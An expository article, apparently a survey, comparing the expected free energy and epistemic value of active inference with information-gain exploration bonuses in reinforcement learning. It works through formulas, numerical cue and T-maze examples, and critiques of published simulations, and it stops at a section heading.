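# Epistemic value in active inference and curiosity bonuses in reinforcement learning

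## Expected free energy and exploration bonuses

Active inference is a theory of perception and action that grew out of theoretical neuroscience, mainly the work of Karl Friston at University College London. It treats both as inference under one probabilistic model, which also encodes the agent's preferences. Reinforcement learning (RL) is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from experience to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Both kinds of agent have to act before they know enough about their surroundings, and some actions are worth taking mainly for the information they provide. Active inference agents choose plans by their expected free energy (EFE), which includes a term for the information the agent expects to gain, usually called epistemic value. RL engineers more often supplement the reward with an exploration bonus, or curiosity bonus, for visiting states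 or taking actions that are new, uncertain or informative.

People make both reassuring and alarming claims about agents that seek information. How to assess those claims depends partly on whether epistemic value in active inference is the same as a curiosity bonus in reinforcement learning (RL). If it is, any claim about its safety or danger applies equally to an RL agent with the same bonus, and experience with such agents counts as evidence. Otherwise, claims about epistemic value need a separate argument.

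### The agent and its model

Both fields often describe the agent's problem as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). At each step the world is in a hidden state $s$, meaning one the agent cannot see directly. The agent receives an observation $o$, whose probability $P(o \mid s)$ depends on the state, and then takes an action, which changes the probabilities of the next state. These probabilities and a starting distribution over states make up the agent's model of the world. The agent's belief is a probability distribution over the hidden states. After each observation, the agent updates this belief by Bayes' rule, which shifts probability toward the states that made the observation likely. *Computational mechanisms of curiosity and goal-directed exploration* (Schwartenbeck, Passecker and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of someone who wants tea but doesn't know whether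 there is milk in the fridge, which is the hidden state. They may look in the fridge before deciding whether to make any tea.

In RL the goal enters as a reward, a number $R(s,a)$ that depends on the state and the action. The agent tries to maximize its expected return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\Big], \qquad 0 < \gamma < 1.$$

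An active inference agent has no separate reward signal. Its goal is a probability distribution over observations, high for those the agent prefers.

### Entropy, divergence and information gain

Comparing expected free energy with exploration bonuses requires three quantities from information theory. The first, entropy, measures how uncertain a distribution is and is defined as $H(p) = -\sum_x p(x)\ln p(x)$. Its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. A fair coin has an entropy of $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$ nats, and a coin with two heads has an entropy of zero.

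The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}[q \,\|\, p] = \sum_x q(x) \ln \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$, measures how far one distribution is from another. It is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. If $q$ is the agent's belief after an observation and $p$ is its belief before, the divergence is the information gain from that observation.

The agent does not know which observation it will get, so it has to average the gain over all the observations it thinks possible. That average equals the mutual information between the unknown state and the observation, $I(S;O) = H(S) - H(S \mid O)$. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes mutual information as the expected reduction in uncertainty about one variable from observing the other. Because this reduction is an average, a single surprising observation can still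 leave the agent less certain than it was. Mutual information is symmetric, so it also equals $H(O) - H(O \mid S)$, which is the uncertainty about what the agent will see minus the uncertainty that would remain if it knew the state.

### The formula for expected free energy

The most common form of the score, as Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, sets it out, is

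$$\mathrm{EFE}(a) = -\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{Q(o \mid a)}\big[\ln \tilde P(o)\big]}_{\text{pragmatic value}} \;-\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{Q(o \mid a)}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[Q(s \mid o,a)\,\|\,Q(s \mid a)\big]\Big]}_{\text{epistemic value}}$$

Here $a$ is a plan, a fixed sequence of future actions. $Q(s \mid a)$ is the agent's prediction of the hidden states under that plan, $Q(o \mid a)$ is its prediction of the observations, and $Q(s \mid o,a)$ is what its belief about the states would be after seeing $o$. $\tilde P(o)$ is the preference distribution, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the predicted observations. Both terms carry a minus sign because the agent minimizes the score. A good plan leads to preferred observations, informative ones, or both.

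Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *Active inference*, build the preference distribution $\tilde P$ from ordinary utilities by making the preferred probability of an observation proportional to the exponential of its utility. An observation worth one unit more than another is then about 2.72 times as probable under $\tilde P$, and $\ln \tilde P(o)$ serves as the reward. The agent chooses among plans in a similar way, with each plan's probability proportional to $\exp(-\mathrm{EFE}/\beta)$, where the temperature $\beta$ sets how random the choice is.

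The two terms come out of a more compact expression, which Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, take apart in a few lines:

$$\mathrm{EFE}(a) = \mathbb{E}_{Q(o,s \mid a)}\big[\ln Q(s \mid a) - \ln \tilde P(o,s)\big].$$

$\tilde P(o,s)$ is the agent's model of states and observations with its preferences substituted into one factor. If the preferences go into the observation factor, then $\tilde P(o,s) = \tilde P(o)\,Q(s \mid o,a)$, and the bracket becomes $\ln Q(s \mid a) - \ln Q(s \mid o,a) - \ln \tilde P(o)$. On average, the first two terms together equal minus the information gain, and the last term equals minus the pragmatic value. This algebra is short, but it is harder to justify starting from that expression, and the justification is disputed.

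### Risk and ambiguity

A rearrangement gives the same score in two other terms:

$$\mathrm{EFE}(a) = \underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[Q(o \mid a)\,\|\,\tilde P(o)\big]}_{\text{risk}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{Q(s \mid a)}\big[H[P(o \mid s)]\big]}_{\text{ambiguity}}$$

Risk is the distance between the observations the agent predicts and the observations it prefers. Ambiguity is the noise that would remain in the observations even if the agent knew the state. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020) gives the example of an agent in a dark room, which reduces ambiguity by switching on the light.

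When expected free energy is written as risk plus ambiguity, the information term is split between the two, as *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) makes explicit. Epistemic value is the entropy of the predicted observations minus ambiguity. Risk is the negative of that entropy, minus pragmatic value. Adding ambiguity to risk therefore gives the common formula, negative epistemic value minus pragmatic value.

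The rearrangement also shows that an active inference agent can prefer a gamble to a certain good outcome, which is easy to miss in the common form. Suppose there are two possible outcomes, which the agent observes without error, and its preference distribution over them is 0.7 and 0.3. A plan that is certain to reach the preferred outcome has an EFE of $-\ln 0.7 = 0.357$. A plan that reaches it 70% of the time matches the preference distribution exactly, so its risk, ambiguity and EFE are all zero. The active inference agent therefore chooses the gamble, while an RL agent with reward $\ln \tilde P(o)$ would choose the certain plan. In the common form, the gamble has the lower EFE because its result provides 0.611 nats of information about a state that the gamble itself made uncertain. Sajid and colleagues describe the general tendency of agents that match a distribution to spend time among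 outcomes in proportion to their preferred probability, whereas agents that maximize reward stay with the best outcome.

Some authors place preferences on hidden states instead of observations, so risk becomes $D_{\mathrm{KL}}[Q(s \mid a)\,\|\,\tilde P(s)]$. This is never smaller than risk over observations, and the difference between the two is the expected divergence between the agent's belief after an observation and the belief that the model that includes the preferences would give after the same observation. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* derives one version from the other by assuming that this difference is close to zero, which it need not be.

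In *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, Champion, Bowman and colleagues (2024) tried to derive four published formulations from a single definition. The four are the two versions of risk plus ambiguity, the pragmatic-epistemic form, and one in terms of entropy and expected energy. The researchers found a definition that yields all four, but no one has justified it, and it allows only preferences over observations that are compatible with how states produce them. For instance, if a sensor errs one time in five, no distribution over two states can make one reading more than 80% likely, so an agent under this definition could not prefer that reading with probability 0.95. Their other definition has a known justification but yields only two of the four, neither of which is the pragmatic-epistemic form. The term "expected free energy" therefore covers several related scores, and the debate with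 RL mostly concerns the pragmatic-epistemic one.

### Salience and novelty

So far the unknown has been the current state of the world. An agent may also be uncertain about the fixed parameters of its model, such as how often a given state produces a given observation. Write $\theta$ for those parameters, and the score gains a term:

$$\mathrm{EFE}(a) = -\,\text{pragmatic value} \;-\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}[Q(s \mid o,a)\,\|\,Q(s \mid a)]\big]}_{\text{salience}} \;-\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}[Q(\theta \mid s,o,a)\,\|\,Q(\theta)]\big]}_{\text{novelty}}$$

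*Planning and navigation as active inference* and *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2025) use "salience" for expected information gain about the hidden state and "novelty" for expected information gain about the parameters. Epistemic value is the sum of the two. Other papers combine the terms differently. For example, *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (2026) writes the score as risk plus ambiguity minus novelty.

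The tea example shows the difference between the two kinds of gain. Whether my tea has milk in it is a hidden state, while the taste of milky tea is a parameter, which someone who has never tried it can learn only by drinking some. Schwartenbeck and colleagues simulate the second case with a rat in a T-shaped maze. The left arm always holds a small reward, and the right arm sometimes holds a large one, but the rat does not know how often. Novelty at first favours the right arm, because a visit there teaches the rat about the odds. The rat stores its knowledge as counts of which outcome followed which state. As the counts grow, each new outcome shifts the estimated odds by less, so the arm's novelty shrinks.

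The two gains can conflict, because salience favours observations whose relation to the state is clear and already familiar, while novelty favours combinations of state and outcome that the agent knows little about. Friston and colleagues have since added an expected information gain about the structure of the model, for an agent that has to discover which of several rules governs a puzzle, but most of the comparison with RL concerns salience and novelty.

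### What an exploration bonus adds

Exploration bonuses differ a great deal in what they measure, but nearly all enter the learning problem the same way:

$$r_{\text{total}} = r_{\text{task}} + \eta \, r_{\text{bonus}}$$

The bonus coefficient $\eta$ sets the weight of the bonus relative to the task reward. In *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025) list bonuses for prediction error, rarely visited states and control over what happens next, along with the information-gain bonuses they study.

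RL algorithms need an exploration bonus because many of them estimate the value of actions from rewards already received, so they have nothing to estimate from until the first reward arrives. Houthooft, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *VIME*, made the standard MountainCar task harder in this way by giving the agent a reward of 1 when the car escapes a valley and no other reward. The traditional remedy is to let the agent act at random some of the time, but random actions hardly ever reach the goal in problems like this. For example, if reaching the reward takes 20 correct choices in a row between two options, an agent choosing at random succeeds about once in a million attempts. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) also argues for a bonus on the grounds that sparse and delayed rewards give the agent little or no feedback on which behaviours lead to success.

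The same difficulty arises in training language models to reason. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) points out that typically only the final answer earns a correctness signal, however many steps led up to it. Researchers have applied exploration bonuses here too. *CDE* (2025) describes a bonus for responses that are surprising under the model's own predictions. It caps the bonus at a fraction of the original reward, because adding the bonus without a cap can make training unstable.

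VIME's bonus is the closest to the formulas above. The agent keeps a probability distribution over the parameters of its model of the environment's dynamics. After each step, the algorithm computes the KL divergence of the updated distribution from the previous one, multiplies it by $\eta$ and adds it to the reward. Averaged over possible next states, this divergence is the mutual information between the next state and the parameters, which active inference researchers call novelty. VIME computes the information gain after each step, and the RL algorithm learns which actions tend to produce it, whereas an active inference agent uses its model to compute a plan's expected information gain before acting.

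According to *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), engineers typically fix the bonus coefficient $\eta$ in advance and tune it by hand, even though it can strongly affect learning and its best value may change during training. A bonus that never fades can do lasting harm because the agent keeps maximizing something other than the task reward. Caron and colleagues therefore want bonuses that shrink to zero as the agent learns its environment, and also allow the coefficient to fall over time.

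### A worked example

Suppose a reward lies to the left or to the right, and the agent thinks both are equally likely. Its uncertainty is $\ln 2 = 0.693$ nats. It can look at a cue that points left or right. If the cue is always correct, one look removes all the uncertainty, an information gain of 0.693 nats.

Now let the cue be right only 80% of the time. After it points left, the agent believes "left" with probability 0.8 and "right" with probability 0.2. The remaining uncertainty is

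$$-(0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2) \approx 0.500 \text{ nats},$$

and the same holds, by symmetry, if the cue points right. The expected gain is $0.693 - 0.500 \approx 0.193$ nats. A cue that is right four times in five thus yields little more than a quarter of the information of a perfect one. A cue that is right half the time yields none, although its reading is as hard to predict as a coin flip.

The full score includes pragmatic value. If the agent has no preference about which way the cue points, the preference distribution gives each reading a probability of one half, so pragmatic value is $\ln 0.5 = -0.693$ for every cue.

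| Cue is right | Pragmatic value | Information gain | Risk | Ambiguity | EFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | −0.693 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 80% of the time | −0.693 | 0.193 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| always | −0.693 | 0.693 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both ways of splitting the score give the same total in every row. With the temperature $\beta$ at 1, an agent would look at the perfect cue about 47% of the time, the 80% cue about 29% and the useless cue about 24%.

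Novelty works the same way. If the rat starts out considering every probability of reward in the right arm of its maze equally likely, its first visit there has an expected gain of $\ln 2 - \tfrac{1}{2} \approx 0.193$ nats about that probability. By coincidence, this equals the gain from the 80% cue to three decimals. After ten visits with a reward and ten without, the expected gain from another visit is about 0.022 nats. The rat still considers reward and no reward equally likely on the next visit, but it would learn little about the reward probability from one more outcome.

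Suppose that looking at a cue requires a detour that reduces task reward by 0.3 units or, for the active inference agent, pragmatic value by 0.3 nats. Under EFE, the detour is worthwhile for the perfect cue (0.693 nats gained against 0.3 lost) but not for the 80% cue (0.193 against 0.3). An RL agent whose bonus is the same information gain, with a coefficient of 1, makes the same choices. With a coefficient of 2, the detour is worthwhile for both cues, and with a coefficient of 0.1, it is worthwhile for neither. The active inference formula has no such coefficient, but someone still has to specify the preference distribution, and sharper preferences increase the loss in nats from the same detour. Sajid and colleagues count the missing coefficient as a difference from RL but acknowledge that the precision of the agent's priors plays an analogous role.

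There are three views of how epistemic value relates to exploration bonuses. The first, which *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) presents as the active inference position, is that epistemic value is distinctive because information seeking is part of the objective itself. The second is that epistemic value is an information-gain bonus under another name, with its coefficient implicit in the preferences. The third, which Wei supports with a formal result, is that epistemic value and bonuses both stand in for the value of information, meaning the extra reward an agent can expect from being able to act on what it learns. The views differ on whether epistemic value follows from minimizing free energy or has to be added by hand, whether its formula matches bonuses already used in RL, and whether agents that have it behave differently.

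## The view that information seeking belongs to the objective itself

Karl Friston and his colleagues argue that an active inference agent seeks information and pursues its goals for the same reason: both lower its expected free energy. If an RL agent explores too little, an engineer has to add a bonus to its reward, but an active inference agent should not need one. Their case rests on four claims: a single objective produces both goal seeking and information seeking, it measures the two in the same unit, curiosity stops when nothing is left to learn, and the agent plans its information seeking.

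### One objective and one unit

Friston, FitzGerald and colleagues (2016), in *Active inference and learning*, give the example of an owl hunting a field mouse. Flying straight at the mouse works only if the owl knows where it is. Otherwise the owl should first fly to a vantage point. The best move depends on what the owl believes, so knowing the value of each state of the world isn't enough to choose it. The usual solution is a belief MDP, a decision problem whose states are the agent's own probability distributions over the state of the world. Friston and colleagues call this elegant but note that it can become impossible to compute because beliefs vary continuously. They propose scoring beliefs by their free energy instead.

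For an observation $o$ that has already arrived, the free energy of a belief $Q(s)$ is

$$F = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[Q(s)\,\|\,P(s \mid o)\big] - \ln P(o).$$

The divergence measures how far the agent's belief is from the exact answer given by Bayes' rule. The other term, $-\ln P(o)$, is the surprise, which is large when the agent's model made the observation improbable. Perception lowers $F$ by correcting the belief. Action can lower $F$ only by changing future observations, so the agent has to use an expected value when it plans. Friston and colleagues therefore assign higher probability to plans with lower expected free energy. Preferences enter this quantity as observations that the agent expects to encounter, and epistemic value is part of the same expression. Critics dispute the step from free energy to expected free energy, but if it holds, curiosity follows from the objective without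 a separate bonus.

In 2019, Sajid and colleagues contrasted active inference with RL. In RL, an information term belongs in the objective only if it helps the agent collect more reward, so a world without reward gives no reason to include one. In active inference, reward is just another observation that the agent may or may not prefer, and a plan has epistemic value even if the agent prefers nothing. They removed the reward from FrozenLake, a standard task in which an agent crosses a grid of ice with holes in it. The active inference agent kept exploring to improve its model. An agent trained by Q-learning, which estimates the value of actions from rewards, did not. But a Bayesian RL agent, which keeps a probability distribution over models of the task, behaved much like the active inference agent. The experiment therefore separates agents that represent their own uncertainty, including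 some RL agents, from agents that don't.

Pragmatic value is an average log-probability and epistemic value is an average difference between log-probabilities, so both are measured in nats. If one observation is twice as probable as another under the preference distribution, it is worth $\ln 2 = 0.693$ nats more, the same amount the agent gains by learning how a fair coin landed. Schwartenbeck and colleagues call this a common currency and predict from it that dopamine neurons, which respond to unexpected reward, should also respond positively to a mildly unpleasant but very informative outcome. In their account, the balance between reward and information depends on both the agent's uncertainty about the world and the precision of its preferences, which is why opponents doubt that the bonus coefficient has really disappeared.

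### When exploration stops and how the agent plans it

An agent cannot expect to gain more information than it lacks, so the epistemic value of every plan falls as the agent learns, and its choices depend increasingly on pragmatic value. No engineer has to schedule this shift, which *Structure learning enhances concept formation in synthetic Active Inference agents* describes as typical in a new setting.

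The claim holds only if the unknown quantity stays fixed. In one simulation by Schwartenbeck and colleagues, a rat could consult a cue that revealed whether a risky arm of its maze currently gave a reward 75% or 25% of the time. When the probability stayed at 75%, the rat consulted the cue for roughly the first third of the experiment and then began going straight to the risky arm. When the probability changed at random from trial to trial, the rat consulted the cue every time, because each trial made it uncertain again.

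Planned exploration has an advantage over random exploration. Schwartenbeck and colleagues removed the term in the score that rewards learning about the odds and set the risky arm to pay off 75% of the time. If the rat's choices were nearly deterministic, it was very unlikely to discover that the risky arm was better. If they were very random, it developed only a weak preference for that arm. With the term intact, the rat explored most at the beginning, when it knew least, while the random rat explored at the same rate throughout.

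The comparison with a bonus for past surprise is less one-sided. An algorithm that computes its bonus after each step, as VIME does, must have an informative experience before it can learn to repeat it. The owl can predict that a vantage point will be informative without ever having visited it. *Active inference, Bayesian optimal design, and expected utility* (Sajid, Da Costa and colleagues, 2021) adds that VIME assumes the agent can observe the state directly, and so leaves out uncertainty about hidden states. However, the owl can plan for information because it has a model to plan with, and model-based RL agents have one too.

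### What remains when a term is removed

Sajid and colleagues also argue from limiting cases. Suppose the agent has no preferences, so that $\ln \tilde P(o)$ is the same for every observation. Pragmatic value then adds the same constant to every plan and cannot affect the choice. What remains is

$$\mathrm{EFE}(a) = -I(S;O \mid a) + \text{constant},$$

and the agent picks the plan with the largest expected information gain. Statisticians have studied this rule since the 1950s under the name of optimal Bayesian design. It tells an experimenter to run the experiment that should teach the most.

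Now suppose instead that no plan offers any information. Only pragmatic value remains, and the agent maximizes expected utility, as in ordinary decision theory. The same result follows for preferences over states, if the score is written as

$$\mathrm{EFE}(a) = -\mathbb{E}_{Q(s \mid a)}\big[\ln \tilde P(s)\big] - H\big[Q(s \mid a)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{Q(s \mid a)}\big[H[P(o \mid s)]\big].$$

The last term is ambiguity, and the middle term is the agent's uncertainty about which state the plan will bring about. If both are zero, only expected utility remains. Sajid and colleagues summarize this condition as the absence of ambiguity and relative risk. If only ambiguity is zero, the middle term still leads the agent to favour plans with a spread of outcomes, such as the 70% gamble that an active inference agent can prefer to a certain win. The difference from expected utility also disappears if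 the agent puts all its preference on a single state.

The algebra is correct, but it does little to show that the combination is special. When one term of any two-term sum is constant, optimizing the sum is the same as optimizing the other term. An RL agent that maximizes $r_{\text{task}} + \eta\, r_{\text{bonus}}$ likewise only explores without the task reward and only seeks task reward without the bonus. Sajid and colleagues also claim that maximizing expected utility is optimal only in the limiting case, but this assumes that expected free energy is the standard of optimality, which is the point in dispute.

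### Three agents in a T-maze

To show the difference in behaviour, Sajid and colleagues simulated a mouse at the centre of a T-shaped maze. Cheese lay in the upper left or upper right arm, with equal probability as far as the mouse knew, and a cue in the lower arm showed which arm held it. The mouse could move twice and could not leave an upper arm once it had entered. Going to the correct arm yielded the reward 98% of the time. On the log-probability scale, the mouse's preference was 6 for finding the cheese, −6 for missing it and 0 for everything else. Three versions of the mouse, each with a different objective, ran 50 trials.

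| Objective | First trial | Later trials |
|---|---|---|
| Expected free energy | Went to the cue, then to the cheese | The same route every time, with a high score |
| Information gain only | Went to the cue and stayed there | Went to the cue, then stayed or returned to the centre, with a low score |
| Expected utility only | Waited at the centre, then entered the right arm | Waited or went to the cue with equal probability; after waiting, chose among all three arms |

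For the information-only mouse, the cue removes all uncertainty about where the cheese is, a gain of 0.693 nats. Entering an upper arm gains about 0.595 nats, because finding or missing the cheese also reveals its location with 98% reliability. The cue is therefore slightly better, and after seeing it the mouse has nothing left to learn and no reason to fetch the cheese. The account of the utility-only mouse is less clear. Sajid and colleagues write that it entered the arm without cheese on the first trial, but then explain its beliefs by the reward it collected there.

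This mouse is also a weak baseline because it compares only fixed sequences of moves, such as "cue, then left". That sequence ends in the wrong arm half the time, just as "wait, then left" does, so visiting the cue seems to add nothing. A mouse that could consider the rule "go to the cue, then to whichever arm it indicates" would expect a utility of $0.98 \times 6 - 0.02 \times 6 = 5.76$, compared with zero for a guess, so it would visit the cue for the sake of the cheese alone. Engineers call planning with fixed sequences open-loop, and planning that lets later actions depend on later observations closed-loop. The simulation shows that an information term helps an open-loop planner, but not whether a closed-loop planner would need one.

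The high score also depends on the scoring rule, which played no part in the mice's decisions. A mouse earned 5 points for reaching the cheese after consulting the cue, 10 for going straight to it and −10 for failing to find it. The cheese was in the left arm in 46 of the 50 trials, so a mouse that always went left would have scored 420, while one that always consulted the cue could score at most 250. None of the mice could discover that the cheese was usually on the left because, as Sajid and colleagues point out, they had removed the mice's ability to learn from one trial to the next.

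### Hidden states and model parameters

Schwartenbeck and colleagues gave their rat the ability to learn, which let them compare curiosity about the current state with curiosity about the model's parameters. They simulated one agent with each kind of curiosity and a third that explored at random. The safe arm always held one food pellet, and the risky arm held four pellets either 85% or 15% of the time. Each agent played 32 trials, and the researchers averaged the rewards across 100 such experiments.

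In a maze without a cue, the agent curious about parameters quickly learned to prefer the risky arm when it was good and to avoid it when it was bad. The random agent learned the same much more slowly. The agent curious about hidden states took the safe arm every time, because it had no hidden state to discover and the outcome in the risky arm was noisy. This happened to be the right choice when the risky arm gave a reward 15% of the time, since it then averaged 0.6 pellets against the safe arm's one. It was the wrong choice when the risky arm gave a reward 85% of the time and averaged 3.4 pellets.

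The ranking changed when the researchers added a cue and let the odds switch at random between trials. Nothing learned on one trial helped on the next, so curiosity about parameters was useless. The agent curious about the current state consulted the cue and did best. With a cue and stable odds, both curious agents clearly outperformed the random agent. The same unpredictable arm can therefore attract a rat that does not yet know the odds and repel one that is sure they are even.

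The researchers gave the simulated agents the correct structure of the task. *eLife* published the reviewers' letters with the article, along with replies by Schwartenbeck and colleagues. Both reviewers initially objected that the model had been tested too little against data that could contradict it. They also asked how far the results depended on starting assumptions, such as the initial beliefs about the risky arm and the value of −2 for finding no reward there, where older models would use zero. The researchers replied that using zero left the general behaviour unchanged. When asked whether one could recover the model's parameters from an animal's choices, they said this was outside the scope of a theoretical paper.

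When revising their article, Schwartenbeck and colleagues added evidence from animals that choose between two options and then wait for a reward. With one option, a signal during the wait reveals the outcome but cannot change it. Pigeons tend to choose this option even when it yields two pellets on average and the other always yields three. They seem to value information that has no practical use, though Schwartenbeck and colleagues acknowledge that the animals may simply enjoy anticipating the reward.

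Other findings fit less well. If the agent adds information to reward, the signal should be equally attractive whether the stakes are high or low. But Blanchard and colleagues found that monkeys cared more about the signal when more water was at stake. Schwartenbeck and colleagues could reproduce this only by also making the simulated agent's choices less random as the options became more valuable. Experiments on exploration have also found that information becomes more valuable when there is more time left to use it. This would be expected if information were valuable because it helps with later decisions, but Schwartenbeck and colleagues acknowledge that their model, as it stands, does not predict it.

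The revision satisfied one reviewer on most points. The other still considered it an engineering paper that made no falsifiable predictions and did not test the model against competitors. In their reply, Schwartenbeck and colleagues conceded that one can often find a set of prior beliefs to explain behaviour that seems to deviate from the model. The objection has some force, because the extra assumption about the monkeys is an adjustment of this kind. But the model makes some predictions that could fail, including those about dopamine and the missing effect of the time remaining.

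### Built-in curiosity as a basis for AI

Some proponents want to build artificial agents on these principles. *A neuro-inspired computational framework for AGI* (artificial general intelligence, or machines with abilities as broad as a person's) attributes behaviour to the agent's own model of the world, rather than to an external reward as in RL. *Decision-Making in Repeated Games* calls expected free energy a principled way to choose between exploring and exploiting, and likens epistemic value to curiosity.

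Proponents also expect such agents to learn from little data. *Active inference and artificial curiosity*, the abstract of a talk at the Fields Institute, a Canadian mathematics institute, contrasts this aim with deep learning. In the simulations it describes, agents must infer an abstract rule from a few ambiguous outcomes. Minimizing expected free energy leads them to try combinations they have not yet seen, which closes "explanatory gaps" in what they know about the causes of their observations. The agents are thus curious about how the world works as well as about its current state.

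Good reward functions are hard to write, and an RL agent with a badly specified one can learn the wrong behaviour. Sajid and colleagues wrote in 2019 that active inference bypasses this problem by replacing the reward with prior beliefs about preferred outcomes. If a designer supplies those beliefs, the problem remains, because a badly chosen preference distribution can mislead an agent as much as a badly chosen reward. Sajid and colleagues also describe agents that learn their preferences from experience, by coming to prefer the outcomes they find they can achieve. This removes the need for a designer to specify a reward, but it also removes the designer's control over the goal. They note that such an agent may settle into behaviour that, from an RL perspective, looks like minimizing reward.

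Claims that these agents are optimal depend on how optimality is defined. *Structure learning enhances concept formation in synthetic Active Inference agents* defines it as maximizing expected reward and information gain together, and describes its own agents as optimal "by definition and construction". An agent can be optimal in this sense and still collect less reward than one that explores less. Testing whether built-in curiosity improves performance requires experiments that compare agents with and without it.

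### Information as a cost

Ortega and Braun (2015), in *What is epistemic value in free energy models of learning and acting?*, accept that under certain conditions one can interpret the information terms in these models as epistemic values or exploration bonuses. They add that one can also interpret the terms as the cost of processing information, as in theories of bounded rationality, which describe decision makers with limited time, memory or computing power.

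Gottwald and Braun (2020), in *The two kinds of free energy and the Bayesian revolution*, set out the mathematics behind this reading. The decision maker starts with a default strategy $p_0$, a probability for each action, and may move to a better strategy $p$. With utility $U$, it minimizes

$$F(p) = -\mathbb{E}_p[U] + \frac{1}{\beta}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[p\,\|\,p_0\big].$$

The divergence measures how far deliberation has moved the strategy from the default, and $1/\beta$ is the amount of utility subtracted for each nat of divergence. This $\beta$ is an inverse temperature, so a large value makes choices less random. The best strategy has probabilities proportional to $p_0 \exp(\beta U)$.

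Suppose two actions have utilities of 1 and 0, the default is to choose either with equal probability, and $\beta = 1$. Always choosing the better action yields a utility of 1 minus a processing penalty of 0.693, which leaves 0.307. Choosing it 73% of the time yields 0.731 minus a penalty of 0.111, which leaves 0.620. The limited decision maker is therefore better off making some mistakes. If the processing penalty becomes ten times smaller, it chooses the better action almost every time.

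The divergence in this formula compares two strategies and is unrelated to curiosity. The decision maker tries to keep it small, whereas an agent tries to increase epistemic value, which compares its beliefs before and after an observation. Both divergences appear in objectives called free energies, so an information term in such an objective does not by itself show that the agent values knowledge. That depends on which distributions the term compares and on its sign. Expected free energy in its pragmatic-epistemic form does reward information gain, and Ortega and Braun present their reading as a complement to the epistemic one. Their point counts against the more general argument that any free energy objective produces curiosity. Gottwald and Braun likewise distinguish the trade-off between utility and processing cost from the free energy used in active inference, which measures how far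 beliefs and policies deviate from a reference model. The two share a mathematical form but have different justifications.

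## The view that epistemic value is an exploration bonus renamed

On this view, expected free energy does reward information, but the idea is not new. RL researchers have used information gain as a reward since the 1990s, and adding it to the log-probability of preferred observations looks much like adding it to a task reward. According to Ran Wei's 2024 analysis, the two are nearly identical.

### Expected free energy as reward plus bonus

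Wei works with belief Markov decision processes (MDPs), which Friston and colleagues considered elegant but often impossible to compute. In an ordinary MDP, the agent sees the current state, and what happens next depends only on that state and the agent's action. When states are hidden, the agent's whole history may matter, because earlier observations may add information about the current state. But a Bayesian belief about the state summarizes everything in that history that bears on the future, so one can treat the belief as the state. In the earlier example of a reward to the left or right, the belief is the probability of "left", and reading the 80% cue moves it from 0.5 to 0.8 or 0.2. The reward for an action is its average over the possible states, weighted by the belief $b$, so $R(b,a) = \sum_s b(s)R(s,a)$. The standard theory of MDPs then applies.

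The expected free energy of a plan is approximately a sum over its steps. As Wei points out, the contribution of each step depends only on the action and on the belief the agent predicts it will have by then. A belief MDP has the same structure, and here its one-step reward is

$$R^{\mathrm{EFE}}(b,a) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{P(o' \mid b,a)}\big[\ln \tilde P(o')\big]}_{\tilde R(b,a)} + \mathrm{IG}(b,a),$$

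where $o'$ is the next observation and $\mathrm{IG}$ is the expected information gain from it. Minimizing expected free energy means maximizing the total of these rewards. The term $\tilde R(b,a)$ behaves like any task reward in RL, since it is an average over states, and $\mathrm{IG}(b,a)$ takes the place of the exploration bonus, with a coefficient of 1. Without it, the agent is an ordinary RL agent with reward $\ln \tilde P(o)$. Wei also proves that a policy, here a rule that assigns an action to each belief at each step, can achieve the same expected free energy as the best fixed plan. The habit in active inference of searching for plans where RL searches for policies is therefore not a deep difference either.

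The two agents still differ in how they predict their future beliefs. The standard version of active inference plans open-loop. An agent that plans to read the 80% cue counts 0.193 nats of information gain for doing so, but then plans its next move from a belief of 0.5, as if it had not read the cue. This agent is an RL agent with a bonus and a poor planner. In "sophisticated" inference, a newer version that Friston and colleagues introduced in 2021, the predicted belief moves to 0.8 or 0.2, depending on the cue. The pragmatic part then matches the belief MDP that RL theory uses to define the Bayes-optimal policy, and the information gain is added to it, so "reward plus bonus" describes this version without any qualification about the planner.

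The bonus also depends on how one predicts future states. Wei predicts the state at each step separately, as does pymdp, one of the main software packages for active inference. If one instead uses the joint probability of the whole sequence of states, the same definition of expected free energy becomes a known shortcut called QMDP. An agent using QMDP plans as if it will see the true state from the next step onwards, so it has no reason to gather information, which counts against the claim that curiosity comes with the objective.

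Friston and colleagues could reply that a reward in RL depends on the state of the world, whereas information gain depends on what the agent believes. They meant the example of the owl looking for a mouse to show why this difference matters. But researchers who work on partially observable problems already have rewards that depend on beliefs. Wei cites $\rho$-POMDPs, a class of problems from 2010 in which the designer defines the reward directly on beliefs, for example to make a robot reduce its uncertainty about an area.

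These rewards usually favour an agent that is already certain, while expected free energy favours becoming more certain, which is possible only if the agent starts out uncertain. A perfect cue has an epistemic value of 0.693 nats for an agent with a belief of 0.5, 0.325 nats at 0.9 and zero at 1. For the task itself, however, more certain beliefs are generally better. Wei warns that the information term can therefore distract the agent from collecting reward, which is also the usual complaint about exploration bonuses.

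### The coefficient is in the preferences

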